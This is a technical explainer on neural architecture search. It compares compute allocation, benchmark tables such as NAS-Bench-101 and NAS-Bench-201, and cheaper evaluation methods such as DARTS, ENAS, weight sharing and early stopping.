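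The search's best network had an R² of 0.876 on temperatures from 1990 to 2018, which the search had not used. The best of eight hand-designed networks had an R² of 0.746. The hand-designed networks were simple stacks of one or five layers in four sizes, so the gap may be due more to how little effort went into them than to the limits of human design.

### One GPU per network or several

All the Theta searches gave each candidate one node. A search on a GPU machine can instead spread each candidate over several GPUs, so that fewer candidates train at once but each finishes sooner. Aach, Inanc and colleagues tested this trade-off at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Early Stopping-based Neural Architecture Search Methods* (2023), using searches that stopped training weak candidates early.

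With 64 GPUs and 256 candidates, they varied the number of GPUs per candidate from 1 to 16.

| GPUs per candidate | Candidates at once | Time for the search | Test accuracy of best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2,601 s | 43.4% |
| 2 | 32 | 3,021 s | 42.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 4,148 s | 42.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 7,886 s | 42.9% |
| 16 | 4 | 13,711 s | 41.4% |

The slowest arrangement took more than five times as long as the fastest and did not produce a better network. All 64 GPUs were reserved throughout, so the reserved time rose from 46 to 244 GPU-hours.

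The networks in this test were too small to keep even one GPU busy, with about 300,000 weights and images of 16 × 16 pixels. When Aach and colleagues ran a search on a single GPU, training four candidates at once instead of one cut the running time from 18,817 to 8,524 seconds and raised the GPU's utilization from 38% to 83%. But the result was similar for networks about 100 times larger, trained on full-size ImageNet, where 4 GPUs per candidate were faster than 16. Using more GPUs per candidate does usually produce the first good networks sooner, which helps if the search may have to stop early.

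They also measured parallel efficiency, which is

E = T₁ ÷ (G × T_G),

where T₁ is the running time on one GPU and T_G the time on G GPUs. A value of 1 means that doubling the number of GPUs halves the time. For searches of 128 candidates, efficiency stayed above 0.75 on up to 32 GPUs but fell below that on 64, so Aach and colleagues recommend at most 32 for networks of this size. The limit probably depends on the number of candidates as well. With 64 GPUs, each one handles an average of only two candidates, which leaves little work to fill the gaps at the end. Maulik and colleagues kept 96% of 512 nodes busy with evolution, but they had 66 candidates per node.

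Very large networks leave less choice in how many GPUs to give each candidate. In the Frontier search, Lupo Pasini and colleagues used 2,048 GPUs per candidate. DeepHyper allowed up to 200 candidates in each run, but the runs averaged fewer than 100. Large searches on Frontier also use software other than DeepHyper. *HARMONY* (2026), for example, describes an evolutionary search for language model designs on 16,384 of Frontier's GPUs.

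### Passing weights from one network to the next

Evolution changes one part of a network at a time, so most of a new candidate is identical to its parent, and training it from random weights repeats some of the parent's training. In *Accelerating DNN Architecture Search at Scale Using Selective Weight Transfer*, Liu, Nicolae and colleagues (2021) therefore started each new candidate with weights from similar layers in earlier ones. The candidates learned faster and scored better, and fully training the best networks at the end was 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast on average.

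Underwood and colleagues studied how this works in DeepHyper on Polaris, a newer Argonne machine with four GPUs per node. (The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility no longer lists Theta among its computers.) Suppose a parent has ten layers and the mutation replaces the fourth. The child can copy layers 1 to 3 and freeze them, so training doesn't change their weights and each step takes less computation. Layer 4 is new, so it starts with random weights. Layers 5 to 10 keep their design but need retraining because their inputs have changed. If every layer is equally likely to change, a child of an n-layer parent can copy (n − 1)/2 layers on average, or 4.5 out of 10. Underwood and colleagues suggest that favouring mutations near the end of the network would save more work, though they did not test this.

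Inherited weights could also make up for short training, because a layer passed down through several generations trains for more epochs in total than any one candidate. But a child's score then depends partly on how well its ancestors trained. This may weaken the protection against lucky scores that AmoebaNet's search got from training every network from scratch.

Passing weights on also creates a storage problem, because any node may need the weights of a network that trained on another. A network the size of the hand-designed one for Combo takes up about 55 megabytes at 4 bytes per weight, so saving 34,000 of them would take nearly 2 terabytes. Much of that would be wasted. Underwood and colleagues used a population of 100 and drew 5 networks at a time, with the best of the 5 becoming the parent. The chance that the network ranked r becomes the next parent is

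C(100 − r, 4) ÷ C(100, 5),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 5% for the best network, 0.3% for the 50th and about 3 in a million for the 90th. The four worst can never be chosen, so the program need not save their weights at all unless the population changes enough to improve their rank.

In searches of 1,000 candidates, a few combinations of opening layers became common, and some appeared in 30% or more of the latest 100 networks. Several nodes often requested the same layer's weights at nearly the same time. Underwood and colleagues therefore propose that each node keep its own copy of popular layers and that the system send a layer to many nodes at once.

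*DataStates*, a position paper, proposes a more general system that captures snapshots of a network during training and clones them so that many training runs can branch off from them. EvoStore (2024), by Underwood, Nicolae and two colleagues, is a storage system for evolving networks and is part of the DataStates project's software collection.

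## Spaces small enough to train every network: NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201

Real and colleagues used about 47,000 GPU-days to compare three search strategies, an experiment that few other groups had the computing resources to repeat. In 2019, Ying, Klein and colleagues at Google and the University of Freiburg designed a space small enough that they could train every network in it, and published the results as a table in *NAS-Bench-101*. A search can look up a candidate's accuracy in the table instead of training it, so comparing strategies takes little compute.

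### From 510 million descriptions to 423,000 networks

Each network in NAS-Bench-101 stacks nine copies of one cell. The cell has at most seven nodes, including an input and an output. Each of the other nodes performs one of three operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, or 3 × 3 max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch. Links run only from earlier nodes to later ones, so there are 7·6/2 = 21 possible links, each present or absent. The number of descriptions is therefore

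2^21 × 3^5 = 509,607,936,

or about 510 million.

Ying and colleagues also limited a cell to nine links. Only 695,860 of the 2^21 link patterns (33%) meet this limit, which leaves 169 million descriptions. Some of these have no path from input to output, and most of the others are duplicates. To find the duplicates, the researchers computed a fingerprint for each cell that is the same for any two cells performing the same computation. This left 423,624 distinct networks, one for every 1,200 or so raw descriptions. (The exact count comes from *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), which swaps the limits on nodes and links.)

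Ying and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times at each length. These 12 runs per network, 5.1 million in total, took over 100 TPU-years. They also equate 50,000 TPU-seconds with about 25 networks trained for 108 epochs, or 2,000 seconds each. At that speed, the 480 epochs that each network received would take about 2.5 hours, and training all the networks would take 119 TPU-years, which is consistent with the reported total. Even 100 TPU-years is about 36,500 TPU-days, compared with at most 22,400 GPU-days for Zoph and Le's search, which ran on older chips.

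### 15,625 networks on three datasets

Methods that share one set of weights among all candidates cannot easily enforce the nine-link limit, so they cannot run directly on NAS-Bench-101. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) is a smaller table without such a limit. Its cell has four nodes and therefore 4·3/2 = 6 links. Each link carries one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, an unchanged copy of the data, or nothing. This gives 5^6 = 15,625 networks. Only 6,466 are distinct, but Dong and Yang trained all 15,625.

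Dong and Yang trained the networks in NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains 151,700 training images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. They trained each network for 200 epochs, and did this two or three times for about 60% of the networks. They also trained the networks on CIFAR-10 for 12 epochs.

Their paper does not report the total compute used. Based on the training times Xu and colleagues allowed for networks from this space, training every network once on all three datasets would take roughly 3,000 GPU-days. The true figure could be much lower, since Lyu and colleagues' time for CIFAR-10 is only a quarter as long, or higher, because this estimate leaves out the repeat runs.

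*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) later added a second table in which the network's cell stays the same and only the widths of its layers vary. Five layers with eight possible widths each give 8^5 = 32,768 networks.

### How good the networks are

More than half of the networks in NAS-Bench-101 classify over 90% of test images correctly. The best one averages 94.32%, compared with 93.12% for a cell modelled on the hand-designed ResNet and 92.95% for one modelled on Inception. A perfect search of this space could therefore beat the ResNet-like cell by only 1.2 percentage points.

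Only 11 other networks come within two standard errors of the best, a gap small enough to be chance. These 12 networks account for 11,570 of the 510 million descriptions, or one in 44,000 (Ying and colleagues round this to one in 50,000). By the 3/p rule, random sampling would need about 132,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

However, good networks resemble one another. Networks up to about six changes apart tend to have similar accuracy, where one change means adding or removing a link or swapping an operation. About 35% of all descriptions lie within six changes of one of the top 12. A search that improves a network step by step therefore has a much larger target than one that samples at random.

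In NAS-Bench-201, the best network is more accurate than ResNet by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.7 on CIFAR-100 and 3.7 on ImageNet-16-120.

### Training the same network again

The repeated runs can be used to measure how much a network's accuracy varies by chance. Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, compared one 108-epoch run of each NAS-Bench-101 network with the average of its other two, leaving out networks that had failed to reach 50% accuracy in any run. The single run differed from the average of the other two by a mean of 0.45 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between ResNet and the best network in the space.

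Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, was 0.83 between the two rankings. Ignoring ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, which here is about 92%.

Agreement is lower among good networks, because their accuracies are closer together. Dong and colleagues ranked the top 20% of the NAS-Bench-201 networks by a single run and by the average of several. The τ between the two rankings was 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-16-120 and 0.70 on CIFAR-100, so a single run put 12% to 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

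AmoebaNet's search removed the oldest network rather than the least accurate one because of noise like this. Ying and colleagues ran both versions of evolution 100 times on their table, and removing the oldest network worked better. Each lookup returned one of the three stored runs at random, so the simulated searches included real training noise.

### What a short run predicts

Dong and Yang measured how well a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy partway through training, or after a separate short run, predicts its accuracy after 200 epochs.

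| Accuracy measured after | Correlation with accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|
| 12 epochs of a 200-epoch run | 0.75 |
| 100 epochs of a 200-epoch run | 0.79 |
| 150 epochs of a 200-epoch run | 0.90 |
| 175 epochs of a 200-epoch run | 0.98 |
| A complete 12-epoch run | 0.91 |

A complete 12-epoch run is a better guide than the first 150 epochs of a long one, because the learning rate starts high and falls to zero by the end of a run, whatever its length. While the rate is high, the weights change a lot from step to step, and the accuracy depends partly on their values at the moment it is measured. By the end of a 12-epoch run, the weights have settled.

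But these correlations cover the whole space, including many poor networks that are easy to recognise. Among the top 10% of NAS-Bench-101, the rank correlation between complete runs of 36 and 108 epochs is only 0.365. A short run can therefore find a group of promising networks but is a poor way to choose among them. This supports training the best candidates in full before making the final choice, as the NASNet search did.

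Short runs can still work better for a fixed amount of training time, because they let the search try more networks. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, Dong and colleagues simulated evolution on CIFAR-10 with 12 and with 200 epochs per candidate. The 12-epoch search levelled off after about 28 hours of simulated training, and the 200-epoch search was still behind after 333 hours. In the space of network widths, the longer runs lasted only 90 epochs, and the search that used them took the lead after about 22 hours.

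### How many evaluations a search needs

The tables also store training times. A simulated search adds up the times for the networks it looks up, as if it had trained them, and stops when the total reaches its budget. On NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang took 0.02 seconds to simulate an evolutionary search with a budget of 12,000 seconds.

Ying and colleagues ran seven search methods 500 times each on NAS-Bench-101. Each run had a budget of 10 million TPU-seconds, enough to train about 5,000 networks for 108 epochs. Training the networks instead of looking up their results in the table would have taken over 900 TPU-years, several times the compute used to build the table.

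The three best methods were the evolutionary search used for AmoebaNet, SMAC and BOHB. SMAC uses Bayesian optimisation, and BOHB adds early stopping of weak candidates. All three overtook random search after the equivalent of training about 25 networks. They matched its final result after the equivalent of about 1,000 networks instead of 5,000, and then kept improving. Reinforcement learning also overtook random search early but approached the best network much more slowly. The final gap to the best network could vary by a factor of about ten between runs of the same method.

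Some of these results depended on the setup. Ying and colleagues first tried an LSTM controller like the one in the NASNet search, but it quickly converged on poor cells, perhaps because many descriptions break the nine-link limit. They replaced it with a simpler program that adjusts the probability of each choice directly. TPE, another Bayesian method, did no better than random search at first. It beat SMAC and BOHB after the researchers changed how they encoded the links, but they had tuned those two methods for the original encoding.

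On NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang gave each search 12,000 seconds of simulated training on CIFAR-10. At Xu and colleagues' training speeds, that is enough to train roughly 90 networks for 12 epochs each. Dong and Yang then looked up the chosen network's test accuracy on all three datasets. The table shows averages over 500 searches.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
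| Reinforcement learning | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| ResNet | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Best network in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

Random search comes close to the other methods, since 90 random draws more often than not include one of the top 1% of networks. On CIFAR-10, none of the methods beat ResNet on average, although ResNet was one of the 15,625 networks in the search space.

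### Whether the results apply to larger spaces

Results from spaces this small may not hold in larger ones. Ying and colleagues checked whether results depend on size by repeating some experiments on the 64,500 cells with six or fewer nodes. Random search and the two versions of evolution ranked in the same order as in the full table. That is encouraging, but the full table is less than seven times as large as this subset, while the DARTS space has 10^18 networks.

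Local search tries small changes to a network and moves to a better one. It did well on the benchmark tables but badly on the DARTS space, where White, Nolen and Savani ran it for 11.8 GPU-days.

Zela and colleagues therefore built a benchmark for the DARTS space, NAS-Bench-301. They trained about 60,000 of its networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each. Some 24,000 were random, and most of the rest came from nine other search methods, so that the sample included plenty of good networks. They fitted statistical models to predict a network's accuracy from its description. The best model had an R² of 0.89 on networks held out from the fitting. A simulated search uses the model's prediction for each candidate's accuracy and takes seconds, whereas one of their real searches took 115 GPU-days.

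A prediction can be more accurate than a table entry, because the model averages out the randomness of training across similar networks. To test this on NAS-Bench-101, Zela and colleagues fitted a model to one run per network and used it to predict the average of the other two. Its average error was 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when they used the first run as the prediction. The model was more accurate than the table once it was trained on about 21,500 networks, or 5% of the space.

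The new benchmark also showed that local search had done poorly in the earlier study because that study stopped too soon. Simulated searches first reproduced the poor result, but when Zela and colleagues ran them about ten times longer, local search went from the worst method to one of the best. They confirmed this by training real networks.

Random search looks much worse in this space than on the small tables. Even after tens of thousands of evaluations, it had not found any of the best networks, while a Bayesian method called BANANAS found better networks than random search did, orders of magnitude sooner. Each real search in this comparison ran only once, but simulated searches, repeated five times, gave similar results.

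Predictions are less reliable for networks unlike those in the sample. When Zela and colleagues left out of the sample the networks that DARTS had proposed, many of which consist largely of skip connections, the models' R² on those networks fell to about zero. The models still ranked these networks fairly well but did not predict how badly they performed.

### A benchmark for full-size ImageNet

NAS-Bench-301 uses the small images of CIFAR-10. In *Accel-NASBench*, Ahmad, Du and colleagues (2024) first looked for a way to train networks with less compute, then built a benchmark for ImageNet. Their space contains variations on MnasNet, a network for phones. It has seven blocks, each with 2 filter sizes, 3 depths, 3 expansion factors and an optional extra module, which gives 36^7 ≈ 7.8 × 10^10 networks.

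They tried different batch sizes, numbers of epochs and schedules for enlarging the images during training. With each combination, they trained the same 20 networks and compared the resulting ranking with the one from a standard training recipe. They looked for the closest match that took no more than about 3 GPU-hours per network. The standard recipe took 5.6 times as much GPU time as the one they chose. On 120 new networks, the two recipes' rankings had a τ of 0.926, so they ordered about 96% of pairs the same way.

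With this recipe, they trained about 5,200 random networks in 17,000 GPU-hours (roughly 700 GPU-days), or a month on their 24 GPUs. The standard recipe would have taken about 95,000 GPU-hours. The 17,000 GPU-hours cover only these runs. Testing the recipe on the 120 new networks, with three runs per network under both recipes, probably added nearly half as much again.

Ahmad and colleagues' best models predicted the ranking of held-out networks with a τ of 0.922. The models predict the results of a low-compute training recipe, so errors from the recipe add to errors in the prediction. Ahmad and colleagues also measured how fast the networks run on six accelerators, so researchers can simulate searches for networks that are both fast and accurate.

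Other benchmarks go beyond images. According to Zela and colleagues, NAS-Bench-NLP contains about 14,000 trained networks for language, and NAS-Bench-ASR about 8,000 for speech recognition. The survey *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (2024) also lists NAS-Bench-NLP11, which uses predictions to cover about 10^53 networks for Penn Treebank.

### Architectures and training settings on SuperMUC-NG

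All these benchmarks train every network with the same settings, which may favour some designs over others. *JAHS-Bench-201* cites research showing that good training settings can matter more than the best architecture. It extends the NAS-Bench-201 space with several such settings, including the learning rate and the activation function. Because the learning rate can take any value in a range, no table could list every combination, so this benchmark also relies on predictions.

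Researchers from the University of Freiburg and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre trained the networks on the centre's SuperMUC-NG supercomputer, using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. At one stage, they had trained 810,000 combinations of architecture, settings and training budget on three datasets. This took 27 million core-hours, or about 33 per combination. They also saved nearly 10 terabytes of checkpoints (copies of the networks' weights). Other researchers can use these to test methods that judge a network without training it in full. Training one of the most important networks took over 45 core-hours on average, while a prediction takes less than a tenth of a core-second.

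Papers differ on the benchmark's size. *PriorBand* (2023) gives 140 million data points, while *PED-ANOVA* (2023) describes 161 million different configurations. Training 161 million configurations separately, at 33 core-hours each, would have taken about 200 times the computing above. The 810,000 combinations had produced 54 million data points, or 67 each, so the larger figures are probably counts of individual epochs.

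Researchers still use the benchmark to test search methods. *DisCoMBO* (2026) goes beyond the original space to make the problem harder. It allows up to 15 cells per stage instead of 5, and seven values for each link, although the benchmark has only five operations. The model also returns an accuracy for these combinations, but nobody knows how good these predictions are because there are no trained networks to compare them with.

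## Searches that avoid training each candidate: shared weights, early stopping and predictors

A benchmark table only covers networks that somebody has already trained. On new data, a search has to estimate accuracy another way, and until 2018 this nearly always meant training each candidate from random weights. The best-known searches used thousands of GPU-days. In 2018, the same year as AmoebaNet, two groups reported searches that took a day or less on one GPU. These searches still covered enormous spaces, but used far less compute on each candidate, which made their accuracy estimates less reliable.

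### One large network that contains every candidate

Zoph and Le's 2016 search trained 12,800 networks, recorded each one's accuracy, and threw away the weights. With three colleagues, they later introduced ENAS, a method that reuses the weights, in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*.

ENAS builds one large network that contains every option in the search space. When it searches for whole image networks, this network has 12 layers, and each layer has six possible operations, each with its own weights. A candidate uses one operation per layer and some of the possible links to earlier layers. The space has 6^12 × 2^66 ≈ 1.6 × 10^29 candidates, but they share one set of 12 × 6 = 72 operations. If two candidates both have a 5 × 5 convolution in layer 4, they use the same filters there.

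The search alternates between two phases. In the first, a controller like the one from 2016 proposes a network for each batch of training images, and the program adjusts only the weights that this network uses. After one pass through the training images, the program freezes the shared weights and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps. At each step the controller proposes a network, which classifies a batch of validation images with the shared weights, and its accuracy is the controller's reward. One cycle of both phases averages about a minute and a half.

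The shared weights receive about 109,000 updates during the 310 cycles of a search. Hardly any candidate is used in more than a few of these updates, but if the controller chose at random, each operation would be used in about 18,000, enough for its weights to become useful.

At the end of the search, the controller generates several networks. The program scores each on a single batch and fully trains only the best one, starting from random weights. On one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, the search took about 7 hours for whole networks and 11.5 hours for cells. The 7-hour search used over 50,000 times fewer GPU-hours than the 2016 search, partly because its GPU was newer.

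The whole network had a CIFAR-10 error of 4.23%, compared with 4.47% for Zoph and Le's, but it had three times as many weights. The cells reached an error of 2.89% with cutout, while NASNet's reached 2.65%. The researchers think the controllers were equally good and that NASNet's advantage came from training many of the best candidates in full before picking one. Their comparison with random search was weak because they trained only one random design from each space.

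### Replacing the choice with a mixture

ENAS still needed a controller that learns by trial and error, because no slope leads from one operation to another. Liu and colleagues created one in DARTS by running all the operations at once and adding up their outputs in adjustable proportions. A connection with input x outputs

ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ × o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) ÷ Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′).

Here o(x) is the output of one operation, and αₒ is an adjustable number that determines the operation's share pₒ. The shares are always positive and add up to 1. A small change in α causes a small change in the loss, so gradient descent can adjust α much as it adjusts ordinary weights.

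For example, suppose a connection can carry a convolution, a pooling operation or an identity. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their outputs be the single numbers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and let the validation loss be (ō − 1)². Every α starts at 0, so each operation has a share of one third. The mixture outputs 0.5, and the loss is 0.25. The slope of the loss with respect to each α is

2(ō − 1) × pₒ × (o(x) − ō),

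which is −0.133 for the convolution, 0 for pooling and 0.133 for the identity. Gradient descent moves each α against its slope. With a step size of 3, which is far larger than a real search would use, the new values are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The shares become 47%, 32% and 21%, the output rises to 0.60, and the loss falls to 0.16. After enough steps, nearly the whole share belongs to the convolution.

A real search must also train the weights inside the operations. DARTS therefore has the same two-level objective as other searches, with the continuous α in place of a single architecture:

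minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α).

Liu and colleagues approximate the trained weights with a single training step of size ξ, w′ = w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), because solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the large network in full before every change to α. They alternate between adjusting α on one half of the training images and w on the other. They also tested a faster version with ξ = 0, which ignores the effect of α on the weights.

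Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem in which α and w are single numbers, L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. The trained weight always equals α, so the real objective is α² − 2α + 1 = (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. If ξ = 0, the method treats w as fixed, and the slope of L_val in α is w − 2. The search then settles at α = w = 2, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. If ξ = 0.5, one training step takes w exactly to α, and the search reaches α = 1.

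On CIFAR-10, the version with the training step had an error of 2.76%, compared with 3.00% for the faster one. Four runs took 4 GPU-days with the training step and 1.5 with the faster version. Keeping the two halves of the data separate mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues adjusted α and w on the same images, the errors in two experiments were 3.56% and 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% from random search.

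At the end of the search, DARTS turns the mixture into an ordinary network by keeping the two strongest inputs to each node, each with its strongest operation. This can change the network abruptly. In the example above, stopping after one step would replace a mixture that outputs 0.60 with a convolution that outputs 0.90. The change helps in that case, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the mixture and the final network may be a weakness of the method.

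With the same training code, the DARTS cell had an error of 2.76%, compared with 2.83% for NASNet's cell and 3.12% for AmoebaNet-A's, both of which came from searches that used far more compute. But on ImageNet, its accuracy of 73.3% was slightly below NASNet's 74.0% at a similar size.

### Fitting the large network into memory

DARTS computes every operation on every connection at every step. During the search, a cell has 14 connections with seven operations each, not counting the option of no connection, so DARTS computes 98 operations per cell, compared with eight in a finished cell. Intermediate results also have to stay in memory during training until the weight adjustments are calculated.

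Liu and colleagues searched with a network of 8 cells and 16 filters in its first layers, then built the final network from 20 cells and 36 filters. When they searched with 20 cells instead, they had to cut the filters to 6 to fit the network on one GPU. The search took twice as long, and the error rose to 2.88%.

A search needs much less memory if it activates only one operation at a time, as ENAS does. Dong and Yang's GDAS (2019) does this while using gradient descent. At each step it adds random noise to every α and, on each connection, runs only the operation with the highest total, but it calculates the gradients as if it had used a mixture. In one search on CIFAR-10, Dong and Yang designed the reduction cell by hand and searched only for the normal cell. The search took about four GPU-hours and found a network with an error of 2.82%.

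ProxylessNAS, a method from MIT, made a similar saving, which let it search directly on ImageNet. It activates only one or two of the options for each layer at a time, so it needs about as much memory as ordinary training. The search took about 200 GPU-hours, or a little over eight GPU-days. This is more than GDAS used, but training on ImageNet takes far more compute than training on CIFAR-10. Searching directly also avoids assuming that a cell that works well on CIFAR-10 will work well on ImageNet.

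### What the published search times leave out

A search time such as four GPU-hours covers one run of the search program, which returns a design without usable weights. For DARTS, choosing the best of the four cells took another GPU-day, and training the winner on CIFAR-10 took 1.5 GPU-days. Liu and colleagues averaged their final error over ten training runs, which took 15 GPU-days in total, nearly four times as long as the search. Training one network with the same cells on ImageNet took 12 GPU-days. If the GDAS network took as long to train on CIFAR-10 as the DARTS one, training it once used nine times as much compute as its four-GPU-hour search.

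Results vary between runs, so a search may be repeated, which adds to the total GPU time. ENAS is usually listed at half a GPU-day, which covers a single run. Liu and colleagues ran it eight times, which took 4 GPU-days, and chose among the results. The error was 2.91%, close to the published 2.89%.

Researchers rarely report the cost of finding good settings for the search itself. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) examined 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found that none gave enough information to repeat its results exactly. Some were missing code, and others did not explain how the researchers had tuned the final networks. Li and Talwalkar say that their own experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

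The totals also exclude the human work of designing the search space, part of which DARTS adopted from NASNet. Even so, the search, selection and all ten final training runs of DARTS took about 20 GPU-days in total, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet's search alone.

### Stopping weak candidates early

A search that trains candidates separately can also save compute by stopping the weak ones early. Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, keeps the best fraction and trains those for longer, then repeats. Despite the name, the fraction doesn't have to be one half. A search that starts with 256 candidates and keeps the best quarter each time works as follows.

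| Candidates still training | Trained up to | Extra epochs in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 epoch | 256 × 1 = 256 |
| 64 | 4 epochs | 64 × 3 = 192 |
| 16 | 16 epochs | 16 × 12 = 192 |
| 4 | 64 epochs | 4 × 48 = 192 |
| 1 | 256 epochs | 1 × 192 = 192 |

The total is 1,024 epochs, the same as training four networks in full. Training all 256 in full would take 65,536 epochs, 64 times as many.

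The search may discard the best network if that network learns slowly and ranks, for example, 70th after one epoch. Hyperband, an extension of the method, reduces this risk by running several versions of the search, some of which give candidates a longer first run.

Other methods try to predict how a training run will end. *AutoBCI* (2026) traces this idea to Domhan and colleagues, who in 2015 extrapolated the learning curve of a partly trained network and stopped the run if it looked unpromising. Later methods also use the network's structure to make the prediction.

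Li and Talwalkar tested whether early stopping alone could compete with the new searches. They drew random networks from the DARTS spaces and trained them with ASHA, a parallel version of successive halving that promotes candidates without waiting for a whole round to finish. Each network started with one epoch, and the best quarter of each round got four times as much training, up to 300 epochs. They also tried random search with shared weights. They trained a large network as in ENAS, but with random choices instead of a controller, and then used its weights to score thousands of random candidates.

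The table gives the compute used for the search, including selecting the final network, and the average error or perplexity of the result.

| Method | CIFAR-10 GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank GPU-days | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 4 | 3.29% | 2 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% | 2 | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% | 1.25 | 55.5 |
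| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% | 2 | 55.9 |

Earlier comparisons made random search look weak because they gave it so few candidates. The DARTS paper trained 24 random networks for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Penn Treebank, and the ENAS paper trained one for each search space. With early stopping, Li and Talwalkar evaluated over 700 for CIFAR-10 and over 300 for Penn Treebank. This closed about half the gap between random search and DARTS on CIFAR-10 and most of it on Penn Treebank.

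They conclude that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS on both datasets. For CIFAR-10, this is generous to random search because it uses the best of ten final training runs, which had an error of 2.85% against 2.89% for ENAS. The average over the ten runs was 3.03%. On Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, close to the 56.3 they list for ENAS, but they could not reproduce the ENAS figure. Liu and colleagues got only 58.6 when they retrained the ENAS cell with their own code.

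Random search with shared weights came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10 and beat it on Penn Treebank, so most of DARTS's savings seem to come from shared weights rather than its gradient-based strategy. But the results varied between runs. A second search on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5, worse than early stopping achieved, and six searches on CIFAR-10 gave errors between 2.85% and 3.00%.

### Whether shared weights put candidates in the right order

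The main objection to sharing weights is that a candidate may do well with the shared weights and badly when trained alone, or the reverse. A filter in layer 5 has to work with many different versions of layer 4, so its weights are a compromise between many networks. In the ENAS experiments, the large network had an error of 8.92% when its weights were trained with random choices, while a single random network trained by itself had 5.86%. Such a loss of accuracy misleads the search only if it changes the ranking of the candidates.

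A rough calculation suggests how accurate the order has to be. Assume that the estimates and the true accuracies both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ between them. If a search picks the best of n candidates by their estimates, the pick will on average be

ρ × m(n)

standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 2,000 candidates, m is about 3.43. With ρ = 0.5, the pick is about as good as the best of 15 networks that the search evaluates perfectly, and with ρ = 0.8 it is about as good as the best of 200.

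The value of such a pick depends on the price. Li and Talwalkar estimate the compute per candidate as follows.

| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 GPU-hours | 12 GPU-hours |
| Early stopping | 19 GPU-minutes | 9 GPU-minutes |
| Shared weights | 0.8 GPU-minutes | 0.2 GPU-minutes |

On CIFAR-10, scoring 2,000 candidates with shared weights takes about 27 GPU-hours. Early stopping could evaluate only 84 candidates in that time. If early stopping ranked those 84 perfectly, shared weights would need a ρ of about 0.7 to find an equally good network, which means ranking about three quarters of all pairs of candidates correctly. Early stopping also misranks some candidates, so the real threshold is lower.

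Li and Talwalkar's experiments on Penn Treebank show that ranking networks by shared weights can be far from perfect. In their best setup, they picked the top network out of 2,000 by its shared-weight score, trained it for 300 epochs, and did this eight times. The validation perplexities ranged from 63.8 to 66.7. Early stopping had found a network with a perplexity of 63.9 among about 300 candidates. With a perfect ranking, the best of 2,000 should beat the best of 300 about seven times out of eight. Only one of the eight picks beat 63.9, and another tied it.

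Training candidates separately also ranks them imperfectly if the training is too short. Li and Talwalkar trained the four cells from their DARTS runs for 100 epochs, the length Liu and colleagues had used to choose the final cell, and then for 600. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two orders was −0.33, and the cell that led after 100 epochs came last after 600. Four networks are too few to show a general pattern, but among the best networks in NAS-Bench-101, the rank correlation between medium and long runs was also low, at 0.365. Li and Talwalkar expect shared weights to obscure the order further.

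DARTS can fail much worse than this. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) identifies many search spaces in which DARTS returns networks with very poor test accuracy, even though it lowers the validation loss of the mixture. On NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang found that DARTS's final network classified only 54.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while random search with separate training averaged 93.70%. Many of these failed networks consist mostly of skip connections. One likely reason is that skip connections need no training, so they are useful from the first step, while convolutions take time to improve.

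The way a search trains the shared weights can also favour some candidates. *Debiased One-shot NAS via Density-aware Sampling* reports that when training samples candidates uniformly, those that resemble many others get too much training, because updates to one also improve similar ones. Unusual networks get too little training and look worse than they are. The paper proposes taking into account how many similar candidates each one has when choosing which to train.

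Another remedy is few-shot search, which uses several shared networks instead of one. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, a single large network shares its weights among all 15,625 candidates. Fixing the operation on one of the six links splits the space into five parts, each with its own large network and 3,125 candidates. Fixing two links gives 25 large networks with 625 candidates each. Fixing all six would give every candidate its own weights, which is ordinary separate training. Few-shot search therefore lets people choose how much compute to spend on a better ranking. The separate networks can start from the weights of the single large network, so training five of them need not take five times as long.

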